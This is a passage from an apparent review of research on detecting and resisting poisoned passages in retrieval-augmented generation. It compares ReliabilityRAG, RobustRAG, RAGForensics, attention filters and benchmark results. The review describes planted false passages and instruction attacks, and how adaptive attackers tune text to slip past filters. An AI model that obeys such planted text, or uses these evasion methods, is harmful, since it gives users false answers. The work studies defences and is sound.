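TRACE also raised false alarms when clean passages agreed with each other. The researchers assembled 17 clean sets in which at least three passages supported the correct answer and tested each with three models. TRACE flagged 39% of these cases, compared with 13% of ordinary clean sets, and in most of the false alarms it identified the correct answer as suspicious. The attack tests used five planted texts per question. A phrase that occurs in only one passage can't meet the recurrence requirement, and Chen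 and colleagues say they haven't validated the method for single-document attacks.

#### Changing the attention itself

Researchers can also alter attention and see whether the answer changes. In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) stop tokens in one retrieved passage from attending to tokens in another, but still let the question and the answer attend to all the passages. The method doesn't remove passages or try to detect the planted one.

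With one planted passage among five, Llama 3 answering and 1,000 questions per benchmark, blocking had a large effect:

| Benchmark | Attack success: normal attention | Blocked | Accuracy under attack: normal attention | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 41% | 17% | 33% | 37% |
| TriviaQA | 47% | 20% | 54% | 69% |
| HotpotQA | 68% | 41% | 15% | 23% |

Attention between passages therefore affects whether an attack succeeds. The Attention-Variance Filter records only the attention weights from the answer back to the passages, so it doesn't measure attention between them. Part of a planted passage's effect may depend on this attention, which occurs while the model processes the prompt.

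Dekel and colleagues suggest that the planted passage changes how the model represents the honest ones. To test this, they took the model's internal representation of one honest passage, hid all the other passages and measured the probability the model gave to the first token of the correct answer. This probability averaged 0.049 when the passages had been able to attend to each other and 0.060 when they had not. The difference is statistically significant but small. The test can't show whether the planted passage or the other honest passages caused it, because the honest passages could also attend to each other and the test was not repeated without a planted passage.

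The order of the passages is a bigger problem for this explanation. In these models, a token can attend only to earlier tokens, and in the main tests the planted passage came last, so it couldn't have changed how the model represented the passages before it. Dekel and colleagues also tried other positions. Averaged over 18 combinations of model, retriever and set size on Natural Questions, blocking reduced attack success by 18 percentage points when the planted passage came last and by 21 when it came first.

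Most of the benefit must therefore come from something else. Blocking also stops a planted passage from using information in the honest passages before it, and stops the honest passages from affecting each other. The experiments don't separate these effects, but they show that a model's attention can contribute to an attack in ways that scoring each passage would miss.

When there was no attack, blocking attention lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model, on HotpotQA questions supplied with only the relevant honest documents. Briefly training the models with blocked attention recovered the loss. Llama 3 then reached 92%, compared with 78% with normal attention and no extra training. But the training also used HotpotQA questions, and the researchers did not give the model with normal attention the same training, so some of that gain may come from training on HotpotQA.

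## Experiments that test retrieved passages for contradiction

A contradiction test compares what the passages claim, which measurements of wording, position and attention don't do. It seems well suited to single-document injection, because an attacker who wants the model to answer 3 normally has to put that answer in the planted passage, where it conflicts with any passage that gives 5.

### How ReliabilityRAG chooses passages

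Shen and colleagues designed ReliabilityRAG for web search, where the order of the results carries some information about how trustworthy the sources are. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone. If a passage doesn't contain the answer, the model replies "I don't know", and the filter sets that passage aside.
2. An NLI model compares every pair of remaining answers. If it gives a contradiction a probability of at least 0.5, the filter draws an edge (a connecting line) between the two passages.
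3. The filter finds the largest group of passages with no edges between them, known in mathematics as a maximum independent set.
4. If several groups are equally large, search rank breaks the tie. The filter compares the best-ranked members first, so a group with ranks 1, 9 and 10 beats one with ranks 2, 3 and 4.
5. The model answers the question again, using only the chosen group.

Because the NLI model compares answers, it can detect conflicts that are hard to find in the passages. In the original tower example, the planted and honest passages don't strictly conflict, but the answers "3" and "5" do. This works only if the answering model outputs "5" from the passage about started towers instead of "I don't know".

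Short answers also leave out any explanation a passage gives for the conflict. If a CorruptRAG passage claims that 5 is outdated and 3 is current, the NLI model receives only "3". An honest correction loses its explanation in the same way.

Thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8 gave similar results to 0.5, because the NLI model's probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1. Step 3 takes only milliseconds even with 20 passages, which form about a million possible groups. Most of the extra time is spent answering from each passage separately. With ten passages and Mistral-7B, the median time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

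### Two cases with five passages

Suppose the system retrieves five passages for the question about the towers of the Sagrada Família. These are the model's answers from each passage alone, in two invented cases:

| Search rank | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | "I don't know" |
| 2 | 3 (planted) | 3 (planted) |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| 5 | 5 | "I don't know" |

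In case A, the filter sets passage 4 aside and draws edges from passage 2, the planted one, to passages 1, 3 and 5. The largest group with no edges between its members is {1, 3, 5}, so the filter drops passage 2 and the model gives the answer 5. The filter would drop the planted passage even at rank 1, because rank matters only in a tie.

In case B, only passages 2 and 3 remain, with one edge between them. The largest groups are {2} and {3}, with one member each. The filter chooses {2} because it ranks higher, so the model reads only the planted passage and answers 3. If the two passages swapped ranks, the contradiction would be the same but the model would answer 5, so search rank alone decides whether the model gives the true or the false answer.

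If no honest passage answers the question, there is no contradiction at all, and the planted passage survives at any rank.

Real searches often resemble case B more than case A. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, only 26% of the passages they retrieved from Google Search for RealtimeQA contained the right answer word for word. The average was 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Other passages may give the right answer in different words, but often very few will contradict a single planted passage.

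### The theorem and the simulations

With a perfect NLI model, the filter always chooses the honest passages if they all agree and outnumber the planted ones. The honest passages then form a group without edges. Such a group can't contain any honest passages if it contains a planted one, so it must be smaller than the honest group.

Real NLI models make mistakes. Let *k* be the number of passages that answer the question and *m* the number of honest ones among them. Let ε₁ be the chance that the NLI model wrongly finds a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest and a planted answer. Shen and colleagues prove that the chosen group is very likely to contain no planted passage if at most one fifth of the *k* passages are planted, *k* is large, and

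ε₁ < μ/*m* and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)*m* − 1) / ((1 + δ)*e m*)

Here *e* is about 2.718, μ is a constant between 0 and 1/2, and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. The chance of failure falls exponentially as *k* grows.

With ten passages, two of them planted, and μ = 1/4, the NLI model may wrongly report a contradiction in at most 3.1% of honest pairs and miss just under 23% of real contradictions. The model that Shen and colleagues used correctly labels about 91% of standard test pairs and 70% of pairs that people wrote to mislead such models. These accuracies cover three labels, so they don't directly give ε₁ and ε₂.

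The limit on ε₁ becomes stricter as the number of honest passages grows. An NLI model that wrongly reports a contradiction in 5% of honest pairs can satisfy the condition only if there are fewer than ten honest passages, but the theorem guarantees protection only for large *k*. The proof also assumes the errors are independent, although one vaguely worded answer could go undetected in every comparison.

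The condition that at most a fifth of the relevant passages are planted is also hard to meet. Natural Questions averages about three honest answers per ten passages, the most of the three benchmarks. If one planted passage also answers the question, a quarter of the relevant passages are planted, and the theorem doesn't apply.

To test the filter with fewer passages, Shen and colleagues simulated 5,000 random graphs per setting. They assumed that the NLI model wrongly labels 5% of pairs of honest passages as contradictory and misses either 20% or 40% of real contradictions. They report that the filter tolerates about three planted passages out of 10 and about seven out of 20.

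The limit of three seems to hold only at the lower error rate. With three planted passages among ten, the chance that at least one of the largest groups contains a planted passage is 1–2% if the NLI model misses 20% of contradictions, but about one in six if it misses 40%. The simulations assume that every passage that wasn't planted answers the question.

### RobustRAG's vote

Xiang and colleagues had already used isolated answers in RobustRAG, their 2024 defence. It combines the answers by a vote, in one of two ways, without selecting passages to drop.

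The keyword version extracts the important words from each answer and counts how many answers contain each word. It keeps a word if its count reaches this threshold:

threshold = the smaller of 0.2 × (number of passages that gave an answer) and 3

The model then answers the question from these words, without the passages. In case A, four passages gave an answer, so the threshold is 0.8. Both "5", with a count of three, and "3", with a count of one, pass it, and the model has to choose between them without knowing the counts. The vote removes a word that occurs in only one answer if at least six passages gave answers. For example, with seven passages for 5 and one for 3, the threshold is 1.6 and the vote removes "3".

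In the decoding version, the model reads each passage separately, and the system adds up the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token. A passage can add at most 1 to a token's total, however an attacker writes it. Suppose the model gives "5" a probability of 0.9 when it reads each honest passage and "3" a probability of 1 when it reads the planted one. In case A, the totals are 2.7 for "5" and 1 for "3", so the system answers 5. In case B, they are 0.9 and 1, so it answers 3.

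This limit allows Xiang and colleagues to prove that some answers are safe from any planted text. In the simplest example, a multiple-choice question, six of nine honest passages support one option and two support another, so a single planted passage can at most change the result to six against three. Xiang and colleagues define certifiable accuracy as the share of questions with both a correct answer and such a proof.

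With Mistral-7B and one planted passage among ten, the certifiable accuracy was 71% on multiple-choice RealtimeQA, 38% on the short-answer version with the keyword vote, and 26–29% on Natural Questions. There is no proof that the defence holds for the remaining questions, but attacks on them may still fail. On short-answer RealtimeQA, the defence reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 80% to 15% with the keyword vote and to 11% with decoding.

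These proofs don't depend on the accuracy of an NLI model. However, an operator can't calculate a proof for a live question, because that requires the right answer and passages known to be clean. The certifiable accuracy also falls to zero when five of the ten passages are planted.

### Accuracy with and without an attack

Shen and colleagues compared the two defences on passages from Google Search, replacing one of ten passages with a planted one. GPT-4o wrote a false passage for each question, and the researchers repeated it ten times within the planted passage, or three times when the task was to write a biography. The table gives accuracy without an attack, with the planted passage ranked first, and with it ranked last. For biographies, the numbers are scores out of 100 from GPT-4o, which compared each text with a reference.

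| Model and task | No defence | RobustRAG, keywords | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | 64 / 43 / 17 | 56 / 53 / 55 | 70 / 70 / 70 |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 56 / 56 / 42 | 46 / 44 / 44 | 60 / 57 / 58 |
| Mistral-7B, biographies | 73 / 64 / 46 | 59 / 56 / 57 | 74 / 67 / 66 |
| GPT-4o-mini, RealtimeQA | 77 / 45 / 55 | 71 / 67 / 68 | 76 / 70 / 76 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 67 / 59 / 64 | 60 / 58 / 59 | 66 / 64 / 66 |
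| GPT-4o-mini, biographies | 81 / 75 / 73 | 61 / 61 / 65 | 80 / 79 / 80 |

ReliabilityRAG caused little or no loss of accuracy on clean questions. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by about one point or less, and Mistral-7B's rose, probably because step 1 removes irrelevant passages. RobustRAG with Mistral-7B lost eight points on RealtimeQA in this comparison, although Xiang and colleagues had found no loss (71%, against 69% without a defence).

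The two defences differ most on biographies. RobustRAG's keyword version has to write a biography from a few words, and it scored 14 to 20 points below the undefended system on clean passages. ReliabilityRAG gives the model the full text of the passages it keeps.

The contradiction test scored well on biographies but may not work for long answers in general. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their planted texts were fairly short and that NLI models are mostly trained on pairs of sentences. Such a model could easily miss one false claim among many true ones in a long answer.

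In a separate test, Shen and colleagues replaced every passage that lacked the right answer with a paraphrase of one that had it, then planted several poisoned passages at the bottom of the results. This gave the contradiction test ideal conditions, because every honest passage supported the right answer. When the last four of ten passages contained instructions to give the false answer, Mistral-7B's accuracy on RealtimeQA was about 52% with ReliabilityRAG and 26% with RobustRAG. Added paraphrases made conditions worse for GuardRAG.

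### Attack success and search rank

For larger searches, Shen and colleagues made a version that retrieves 50 passages. It draws two of them at random, has the model answer from that pair, and repeats this 20 times. It then tests the 20 answers for contradictions. Higher-ranked passages are more likely to be drawn, because each rank has 0.9 times the weight of the one above it.

When the planted text was an instruction to give the false answer, attack success against Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA was about 22% with the text at rank 1 and 1% at rank 50. The rank 1 result was worse than RobustRAG's. The good result at rank 50 is only weak evidence for the contradiction test, because a passage at that rank rarely reaches the model. Its weight is about 0.06%, so the chance of drawing it even once in 40 draws is roughly 2%.

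Shen and colleagues also recorded how often the filter's final group of passages included the planted one. It did for 61% of the questions when the planted passage was at rank 1, 12% at rank 25 and 0.8% at rank 50. Even when the filter kept a top-ranked planted passage, the model often ignored it if it was also given unpoisoned passages.

### How much of the protection comes from contradictions

One of the paper's robustness tests makes it possible to estimate this. Shen and colleagues reversed each verdict of the NLI model with a fixed probability, to imitate a less accurate one. At a probability of one half, the verdicts are coin tosses and contain no information about contradictions. These are the accuracies for Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, with ten passages and the instruction attack:

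| Rank of the planted passage | No defence | Coin-toss verdicts | Real verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 55% | 68% |
| 10 | 12% | 51% | 60% |

When the planted passage came last, ReliabilityRAG gained 48 points, and a version that used coin tosses still gained 39. The other parts of the method must have produced those 39 points. They remove passages without an answer, pass fewer passages to the model and prefer high-ranked ones, all of which work against a planted passage at the bottom of the list.

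When the planted passage came first, coin tosses gained only six of the 19 points, so most of the improvement depended on real verdicts. Shen and colleagues correctly present the coin-toss test as evidence that the method still works with a poor NLI model. The result also means that ReliabilityRAG's overall results overstate how much a contradiction test can do by itself, particularly in a collection where search rank doesn't indicate which passages to trust.

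### Why isolation fails on questions that need several passages

Suppose a user asks what year the architect of the Sagrada Família died. One passage names Antoni Gaudí as the architect, and another gives 1926 as the year Gaudí died. Answering the question requires both passages. Given either one alone, the model replies "I don't know" unless it can already identify the architect.

A planted passage claiming that the architect died in 1931 does answer the question by itself. ReliabilityRAG would set both honest passages aside, find no contradictions and keep only the planted one. The model would then be more likely to give the false answer than if it had read all three passages. RobustRAG fails in the same way, because only the planted passage contributes a vote.

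Choudhary and colleagues found that on HotpotQA's multi-article questions, the answers from single passages were always "I don't know". Their attention filter, which processes the passages together, let fewer attacks succeed than RobustRAG's keyword version in all six HotpotQA tests. Shen and colleagues tested ReliabilityRAG on RealtimeQA, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and biographies, so their results don't cover this weakness of single-passage answers.

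Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking a complex question into simpler ones and applying the defence to each. In the example, the system would first ask who the architect was and then when Gaudí died. This could restore the contradiction, because the second question has an honest answer in a single passage. The method depends on dividing the question correctly, and an attacker could target either of the simpler questions.

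RobustRAG can also answer from groups of passages. With groups of three, Mistral-7B lost no clean accuracy on RealtimeQA, where the decoding version had lost seven points with single passages. But one planted passage can spoil the answer of its whole group, and ten passages make only four groups, so the certifiable accuracy falls.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) samples overlapping groups of three from eight retrieved passages and combines the results. In its standard tests, one of the eight passages is planted. If the groups are random, 37.5% of them contain the planted passage, while 11% contain a given pair of passages. On a question that needs exactly two passages, far more groups would therefore contain the planted answer than the complete honest one.

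### Using a language model as the judge

RAGForensics, described by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, starts after an attack has succeeded. A user reports a wrong answer, and the system looks for the passages responsible:

1. It retrieves the top *k* passages for the user's question.
2. A language model reads each passage separately and judges whether it tries to make a reader give the reported answer. The instructions tell the model to ignore its own knowledge and whether the answer is correct.
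3. The system removes the passages that the model flags and retrieves again, until it has found *k* passages that the model does not flag.

If the model answered 3 and a user reported this, RAGForensics would flag each passage that supports that answer. RAGForensics doesn't need to compare passages with each other, so it should work whether all the retrieved passages are planted or only one is.

The researchers collected 50 successful attacks for each combination of three benchmarks and three attack methods. They planted five passages per question, and the system retrieved five passages at a time. GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, missed at most 3.2% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine ones.

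Simpler methods did much worse against the basic PoisonedRAG attack. A search for passages containing keywords from the wrong answer missed at most 4% of the planted passages, but it flagged 29% to 49% of the legitimate ones, depending on the benchmark, evidently because many of them mention the wrong answer without supporting it. When the researchers asked the answering model which passages it had used, its explanations missed 19% to 33% of the planted ones.

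RAGForensics is accurate partly because the user has already reported that the answer is wrong, which is the hardest part to determine. The judge only has to find the passages that support that answer. If a user reported the correct answer, 5, as an error, the same procedure would flag the legitimate passages and remove them from the collection. An operator would therefore have to check reports before acting on them, especially since an attacker could submit false ones.

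The judge also can't tell a planted passage from an honest mistake. An old article that gives 3 because only three towers were complete at the time supports the reported answer as clearly as a planted passage does. The tests used only errors caused by attacks, so the low false-positive rate doesn't show how often the judge would mistake an honest passage for a planted one when the wrong answer has an ordinary cause.

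Zhang and colleagues offer a check for errors that the passages did not cause. After removing the flagged passages, the system asks the question again. If the model still gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from its training.

### Conflict with the model's own knowledge

A passage can also contradict what the model learned in training. Checking for this can give the opposite result from comparing passages with each other. If all five retrieved passages are planted and agree on the answer 3, comparing them finds no contradiction, but checking them against the model can find one if it learned a different number. If nine honest passages report a new tower, they agree with each other but all contradict the outdated information the model learned.

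TrustRAG's second stage uses the model's memory in this way, but that memory is much weaker on some subjects than on others. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B without retrieved passages answered 30% of the Natural Questions correctly, but only 8% of the short-answer questions in RealtimeQA, which are about current news. For most of the news questions, the model had no correct answer from memory to compare with the passages.

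Shen and colleagues tested AstuteRAG, which was designed to reconcile retrieved passages with the model's own knowledge but not to resist attacks. Without an attack, it reduced accuracy on RealtimeQA from 64% to 43% for Mistral-7B and from 77% to 60% for GPT-4o-mini. On Natural Questions, Mistral-7B lost no accuracy and GPT-4o-mini lost about eight points. These results fit the idea that the method does harm when the model's own knowledge is weak, although a small Llama 3.2 model lost no accuracy on either benchmark.

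Neither kind of conflict shows which side is wrong. ReliabilityRAG's edges have no direction, so an edge between 3 and 5 means only that they can't both be right. To choose between them, ReliabilityRAG's filter uses the number of passages and their search rank, while RAGForensics uses a user's report and TrustRAG uses the model's memory. If the model's memory held that four towers were completed, both 3 and 5 would contradict it, so it would give no basis for keeping the honest passage.

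## Comparisons by other teams and tests against attackers who know the filter

Most of the results so far come from the teams that designed the filters, and each team chose its own attacks, models and number of planted passages. Two other teams have each compared several defences under the same conditions, but no defence appears in both comparisons.

### The 2025 benchmark and its seven defences

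The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers 13 attacks and seven defences. Seven of the attacks are meant to produce a particular false answer, and the other six are meant to make the system refuse to answer. The questions come from Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO, SQuAD and BoolQ. For each type of attack and each question set, the researchers chose 100 questions for which the system did not already give the attacker's answer. The system retrieved five passages, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers.

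The attacker seems to have planted five passages per question, because on HotpotQA the planted passages filled all five places with none left over. This was true even for CorruptRAG, an attack designed to work with one passage.

Only two of the seven defences are pure detectors. One removes passages with high perplexity. The other removes passages with unusually long embeddings, because a longer embedding can have a higher dot product with the question. Paraphrasing rewords the question before retrieval, and InstructRAG asks the model to explain how the passages support its answer. The other three are RobustRAG's vote, AstuteRAG and TrustRAG. These are the attack success rates on Natural Questions for PoisonedRAG and for two versions of CorruptRAG, one with fixed wording and one that a language model rewrites as ordinary prose:

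| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG, fixed wording | CorruptRAG, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 89% | 88% |
| Perplexity | 60% | 90% | 89% |
| Embedding length | 61% | 90% | 89% |
| Paraphrasing | 62% | 96% | 83% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 53% | 62% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 59% | 69% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 25% | 26% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 3% | 4% |

Neither detector reduced the success of any of the 13 attacks on Natural Questions by more than two percentage points, and in a few cases success rose by three or four.

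Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the collection, whose texts come from many sources and differ so much that no threshold separates planted from honest ones. Embedding length is even harder to use because the benchmark's retriever defaults to cosine similarity, which ignores length. An attacker therefore gains nothing from a longer embedding, and a detector that checks length has little to find.

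The paper's benchmark is good evidence against using perplexity or embedding length to detect poisoned text. The paper concludes more broadly that current detection methods cannot identify well-crafted poisoned text, but the benchmark provides no evidence either way about FilterRAG, GMTP, GuardRAG, RAGDefender, the Attention-Variance Filter, ReliabilityRAG or RAGForensics. It doesn't include them, and several appeared only later.

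TrustRAG, which the benchmark classes as a hybrid, did far better, but it's doubtful how much of this came from detection. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, 96% of the retrieved passages were planted, so GPT-4o-mini had almost no clean text to read. With TrustRAG it still answered 68% of the questions correctly, and most of those answers must have come from what it learned in training. This fits what the researchers found in TrustRAG's logs, where the clustering stage often removed all five passages, even when none was poisoned. In most settings, TrustRAG's accuracy was more than 20% below that of an unattacked system without a defence.

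### How attacks built around a single strong text fared

To see how honest competition changes the results, the benchmark team added correct texts to each collection, either five or 30 per question. GPT-4o-mini wrote these texts, and each one begins with the question, so the retriever finds them easily. On Natural Questions, the additions had these effects without any defence:

| Collection | PoisonedRAG: share of retrieved passages, success | CorruptRAG, fixed wording | CorruptRAG, rewritten |
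|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96%, 62% | 86%, 89% | 95%, 88% |
| 5 correct texts added | 48%, 11% | 7%, 14% | 40%, 50% |
| 30 correct texts added | 19%, 3% | 0%, 0% | 17%, 20% |

The last row is the benchmark's closest match to a test with one planted passage. PoisonedRAG and the rewritten CorruptRAG each averaged slightly less than one passage among the five retrieved. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 3% of the questions and CorruptRAG on 20%. On MS-MARCO with 30 correct texts added, the rewritten CorruptRAG still succeeded on 44%.

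According to the paper's summary of findings, the fixed-wording version is the one that stays effective in these harder conditions, but the results support this only for the rewritten version. Several of the researchers had also invented CorruptRAG, so they were not neutral judges of it, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

These results qualify the formal argument for detection, which relies on several honest passages agreeing on the right answer. Such agreement protected the system well against PoisonedRAG even without a filter, but less well against a passage that gives a reason for contradicting the others. Part of the protection came from honest texts pushing planted ones out of the retrieved set, which happens less often in a real collection, where few documents begin with the user's exact question.

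The same additions made TrustRAG lose even more accuracy. Zhang and colleagues don't say why, but 30 texts that share an opening sentence and an answer form the kind of tight group that a cluster filter deletes.

### A re-test of five filters

The paper that introduces InceptionRAG, by a different team also led by a researcher named Zhang, contains a comparison of five filters that the benchmark left out. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer the questions and planted two passages per question where the system retrieved ten. For PoisonedRAG, they found these success rates:

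| Filter | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 76.2% | 51.3% |
| Attention-Variance Filter | 16.7% | 49.0% | 36.7% |
| FilterRAG | 3.4% | 11.6% | 37.0% |
| Contradiction graph (ReliabilityRAG) | 20.1% | 65.0% | 49.6% |
| RAGForensics | 9.2% | 13.4% | 8.2% |
| RAGDefender | 1.0% | 13.0% | 7.0% |

Every filter reduced the attack's success, but often not by much. In seven of the 15 combinations of filter and benchmark, more than half of the PoisonedRAG attacks that worked without a filter still worked with one. On MS-MARCO, the contradiction graph stopped hardly any attacks. These results cast doubt on the InceptionRAG paper's own claim that passages carrying a whole false answer leave readily detectable traces.

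The ranking also changes with the attack. RAGDefender did well against PoisonedRAG, but it was the second-worst of the five filters against an older attack that plants instructions instead of false facts. It let through 20.1% on Natural Questions, while FilterRAG and RAGForensics let through less than 1%.

InceptionRAG introduces an attack that is not confined to one passage and reports that it gets past these filters more often than older attacks do. The new attack looks better if the filters stop the older ones, so bias is unlikely to explain the weak results for the attention filter and the contradiction graph against those older attacks. Errors or unsuitable settings still could, since the filters' designers did not run these tests.

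Some of the reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. The bypass rate is the share of originally successful attacks that survive a filter, so multiplying it by the undefended success rate should give a figure no higher than the success rate with the filter. For PoisonedRAG and the contradiction graph on Natural Questions, this gives 0.686 × 32.3% = 22.2%, but the reported success rate with the filter is 20.1%. The two figures may come from different runs. Each benchmark appears to have 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

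A more serious gap is that the comparison measures only attack success and bypass rate, not how many questions the system answered correctly after filtering. A filter that deleted every passage containing an answer would do very well on both measures.

### Why the filters' own papers give different results

The filters' designers tested them under quite different conditions. All the results in this table are for Natural Questions except those for RAGForensics, which cover three benchmarks:

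| Filter | Conditions in its own paper | Result there | Attack success in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-Variance Filter | 1 planted in 10, average of five models | Attack success falls from 7.7% to 3.7% | 16.7% |
| FilterRAG | 2 planted and 2 honest, GPT-4 | Attack success falls from 87% to 3% | 3.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 1 planted in 10, Mistral-7B | Accuracy falls from 60% to 57–58% | 20.1% |
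| RAGForensics | 5 planted, a user reports the wrong answer | Misses at most 3.2% of planted passages | 9.2% |
| RAGDefender | 5 planted, average of six models | 10% of attacks still succeed | 1.0% |

Some of the gaps have little to do with the filters. With the attention filter in place, attacks succeeded four times as often in the re-test as in the filter's own paper, but so did attacks with no filter. In both cases the filter stopped about half of the attacks. The success rate without a filter depends on the answering model, the honest passages and even the model that writes the planted text. In the 2025 benchmark, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of the Natural Questions when GPT-4o-mini wrote its passages and on 84% when GPT-4.1 did, with the same model answering.

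The number of planted passages affects different filters in opposite ways. Two is close to ideal for RAGDefender. If it correctly estimates that two passages are planted, it deletes the two most similar passages in the set. Two PoisonedRAG passages about the same question, each containing the same false answer, will very often be that pair. With one planted passage there is no such pair, so the 1.0% doesn't indicate how RAGDefender would handle an attacker who plants only one.

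For the attention filter, two planted passages are harder to detect than one because they share the attention. Suppose each of them receives a share *s* and the other eight divide the rest equally. The variance of the ten scores is then:

variance = (*s* − 10)² / 4

With the published threshold of 26.2, the filter acts only if *s* is above about 20.2%. Two planted passages can therefore receive 40% of the attention together without triggering it, whereas a single planted passage triggers it at about 25%. This may partly explain why most attacks got past the filter on HotpotQA and MS-MARCO in the re-test. Gemini is also a closed model, so the team must have taken the attention weights from another model, which may have relied on different passages.

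The contradiction graph suffers most from a shortage of honest answers. ReliabilityRAG keeps the largest group of passages that don't contradict each other, so it keeps two planted passages with the same answer over one honest passage. According to the 2025 benchmark, a search of the Natural Questions collection usually returns only one passage with the correct answer among the top five. The re-test used the same collection and retriever but retrieved ten passages. The benchmark team found that retrieving more from this collection adds mostly irrelevant text, so the planted passages, though a small minority of the ten, were probably often a majority of those that answered the question.

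ReliabilityRAG's original tests, by contrast, used passages from Google Search, about three in ten of which contained the right answer, and added only one planted passage. The original method also compares the short answers that a model gives from each passage, whereas the InceptionRAG paper describes the re-tested version as detecting contradictions among the passages themselves. If that description is literal, the NLI model had to compare whole passages, which is harder, as the example of the completed and started towers showed.

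The choice of threshold probably explains FilterRAG's mixed results. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the filter did about as well as in its own paper, but on MS-MARCO 37% of attacks succeeded, compared with 9% in the original tests with GPT-4. In tests by Edemacu and colleagues, a higher threshold let many more attacks through on MS-MARCO. In describing the filters, the InceptionRAG paper calls FilterRAG's threshold "predefined" but gives no value. The description also mentions only words related to the question, while the original filter also counts the words of a smaller model's answer, which raises the scores of planted passages.

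RAGForensics had a harder task in the re-test than in its own paper, where a user had already reported the wrong answer. The InceptionRAG team used it as a filter before the model answers, so the judging model had to judge without such a report whether a passage would lead to a wrong answer. RAGForensics still stopped over 70% of PoisonedRAG's successful attacks on every benchmark. The judging model may have identified false statements using knowledge from its training, or it may have flagged most passages that gave any direct answer. Accuracy figures would help show which happened.

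### A simple rule that does almost as well

Choudhary and colleagues compared their attention filter with several defences that need less computation, in tests where one passage in ten was planted. One defence removes the passage that a reranker scores as most relevant to the question. Rerankers are normally used to keep such passages, but a planted passage has to be relevant to be retrieved, and it usually answers the question more directly than the other passages do.

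The following are average success rates over Mistral-7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4o on three sets of questions. Paradox is another attack that plants false statements:

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Instruction attack | Paradox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 44% | 35% |
| Remove the passage with the highest perplexity | 20% | 16% | 38% |
| Remove the most relevant passage (ColBERTv2) | 7% | 4% | 11% |
| Attention-Variance Filter (α = ∞) | 7% | 8% | 4% |

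Removing the passage most relevant to the question worked as well against PoisonedRAG as the attention filter did. The attention filter was clearly better only against Paradox. So for some attacks, a defender can judge passages by how well they fit the question, without knowing how the model used them.

The rule is unattractive in practice because it deletes a passage from every set, and in an unattacked set the deleted passage is probably the best one. The attention filter does better, leaving about three quarters of clean sets unchanged. But the comparison suggests that the filter is partly detecting direct answers to the question, which clean passages can also contain.

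### An attacker who knows about the attention filter

None of the older attacks in these comparisons is designed to avoid the filters. Choudhary and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who knew how their filter worked and had full access to the model and the honest passages. For each question, the attacker searched automatically for a planted text that would pass the filter and still produce the target answer.

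They tried two search methods with Llama 2 and Mistral-7B on three sets of questions, which gives 12 combinations. On average, 22.08% of the attacks succeeded, with rates from 10% to 35%. Each combination covered only 20 questions, so one question changes its success rate by five percentage points, and the highest rate represents seven questions.

The researchers also favoured questions on which existing attacks had already fooled the undefended system, which makes the rates look higher than they would on a random sample. For example, the adaptive attacker succeeded on seven of 20 questions from Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, while an ordinary PoisonedRAG passage got past the same filter on 4% of 100 questions. If the 20 questions came from those 100 and the adaptive attacker would have failed on the other 80, the comparable rate would be 7%. The rate could also be much higher, since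 nobody tested the adaptive attack on those 80.

Choudhary and colleagues note that the attacks still succeeded less often than attacks on an undefended system. A fair comparison would need the undefended success rate on the same 20 questions, which is likely to be high because of how they chose the questions.

The search took between 1.7 and 5.2 hours per question on average, depending on the model, method and questions. That is roughly a thousand times as long as writing an ordinary PoisonedRAG passage. The slowest combination took 4.3 days for its 20 questions on one H100, a powerful graphics processor. Choudhary and colleagues therefore regard the adaptive attack as an extreme case, not a practical threat.

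Needing five hours of computing per question would certainly discourage someone who wanted to change thousands of answers, but it would matter much less to someone with a strong interest in one. The knowledge required is a bigger obstacle. An outsider usually can't inspect the model's internals or be sure which genuine passages will accompany the planted one, and a text tuned to nine particular passages may fail when the collection changes. But the test used existing search methods with their standard settings and stopped after 100 steps. A method designed for this purpose might do better, so 35% isn't an upper limit.

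Other filters may take less effort to evade. One simple change to the planted text got most of it past the wording filter that Kumar and Sahaym tested, and RAGDefender and GuardRAG were also weaker against attackers who took them into account.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

In nearly all of these tests, every question is under attack or half the sets are. An operator may see one attack in thousands of questions, and then even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. If *p* is the share of questions under attack, *d* the share of attacks the detector catches and *f* the share of clean sets it flags:

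share of flags that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose that attackers target one question in 10,000, and that a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of clean sets. In 10,000 questions, it will correctly flag 0.9 attacks on average and wrongly flag about 500 clean sets:

0.9 / (0.9 + 500) ≈ 0.2%

Only about one flag in 560 would be right. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag at most one clean set in about 11,000. None of the studies here used enough clean questions to measure a rate that low.

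The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common attacks are. If attackers targeted one question in 100, perhaps because many people have an interest in the system's subject, about 15% of the same detector's flags would be right.

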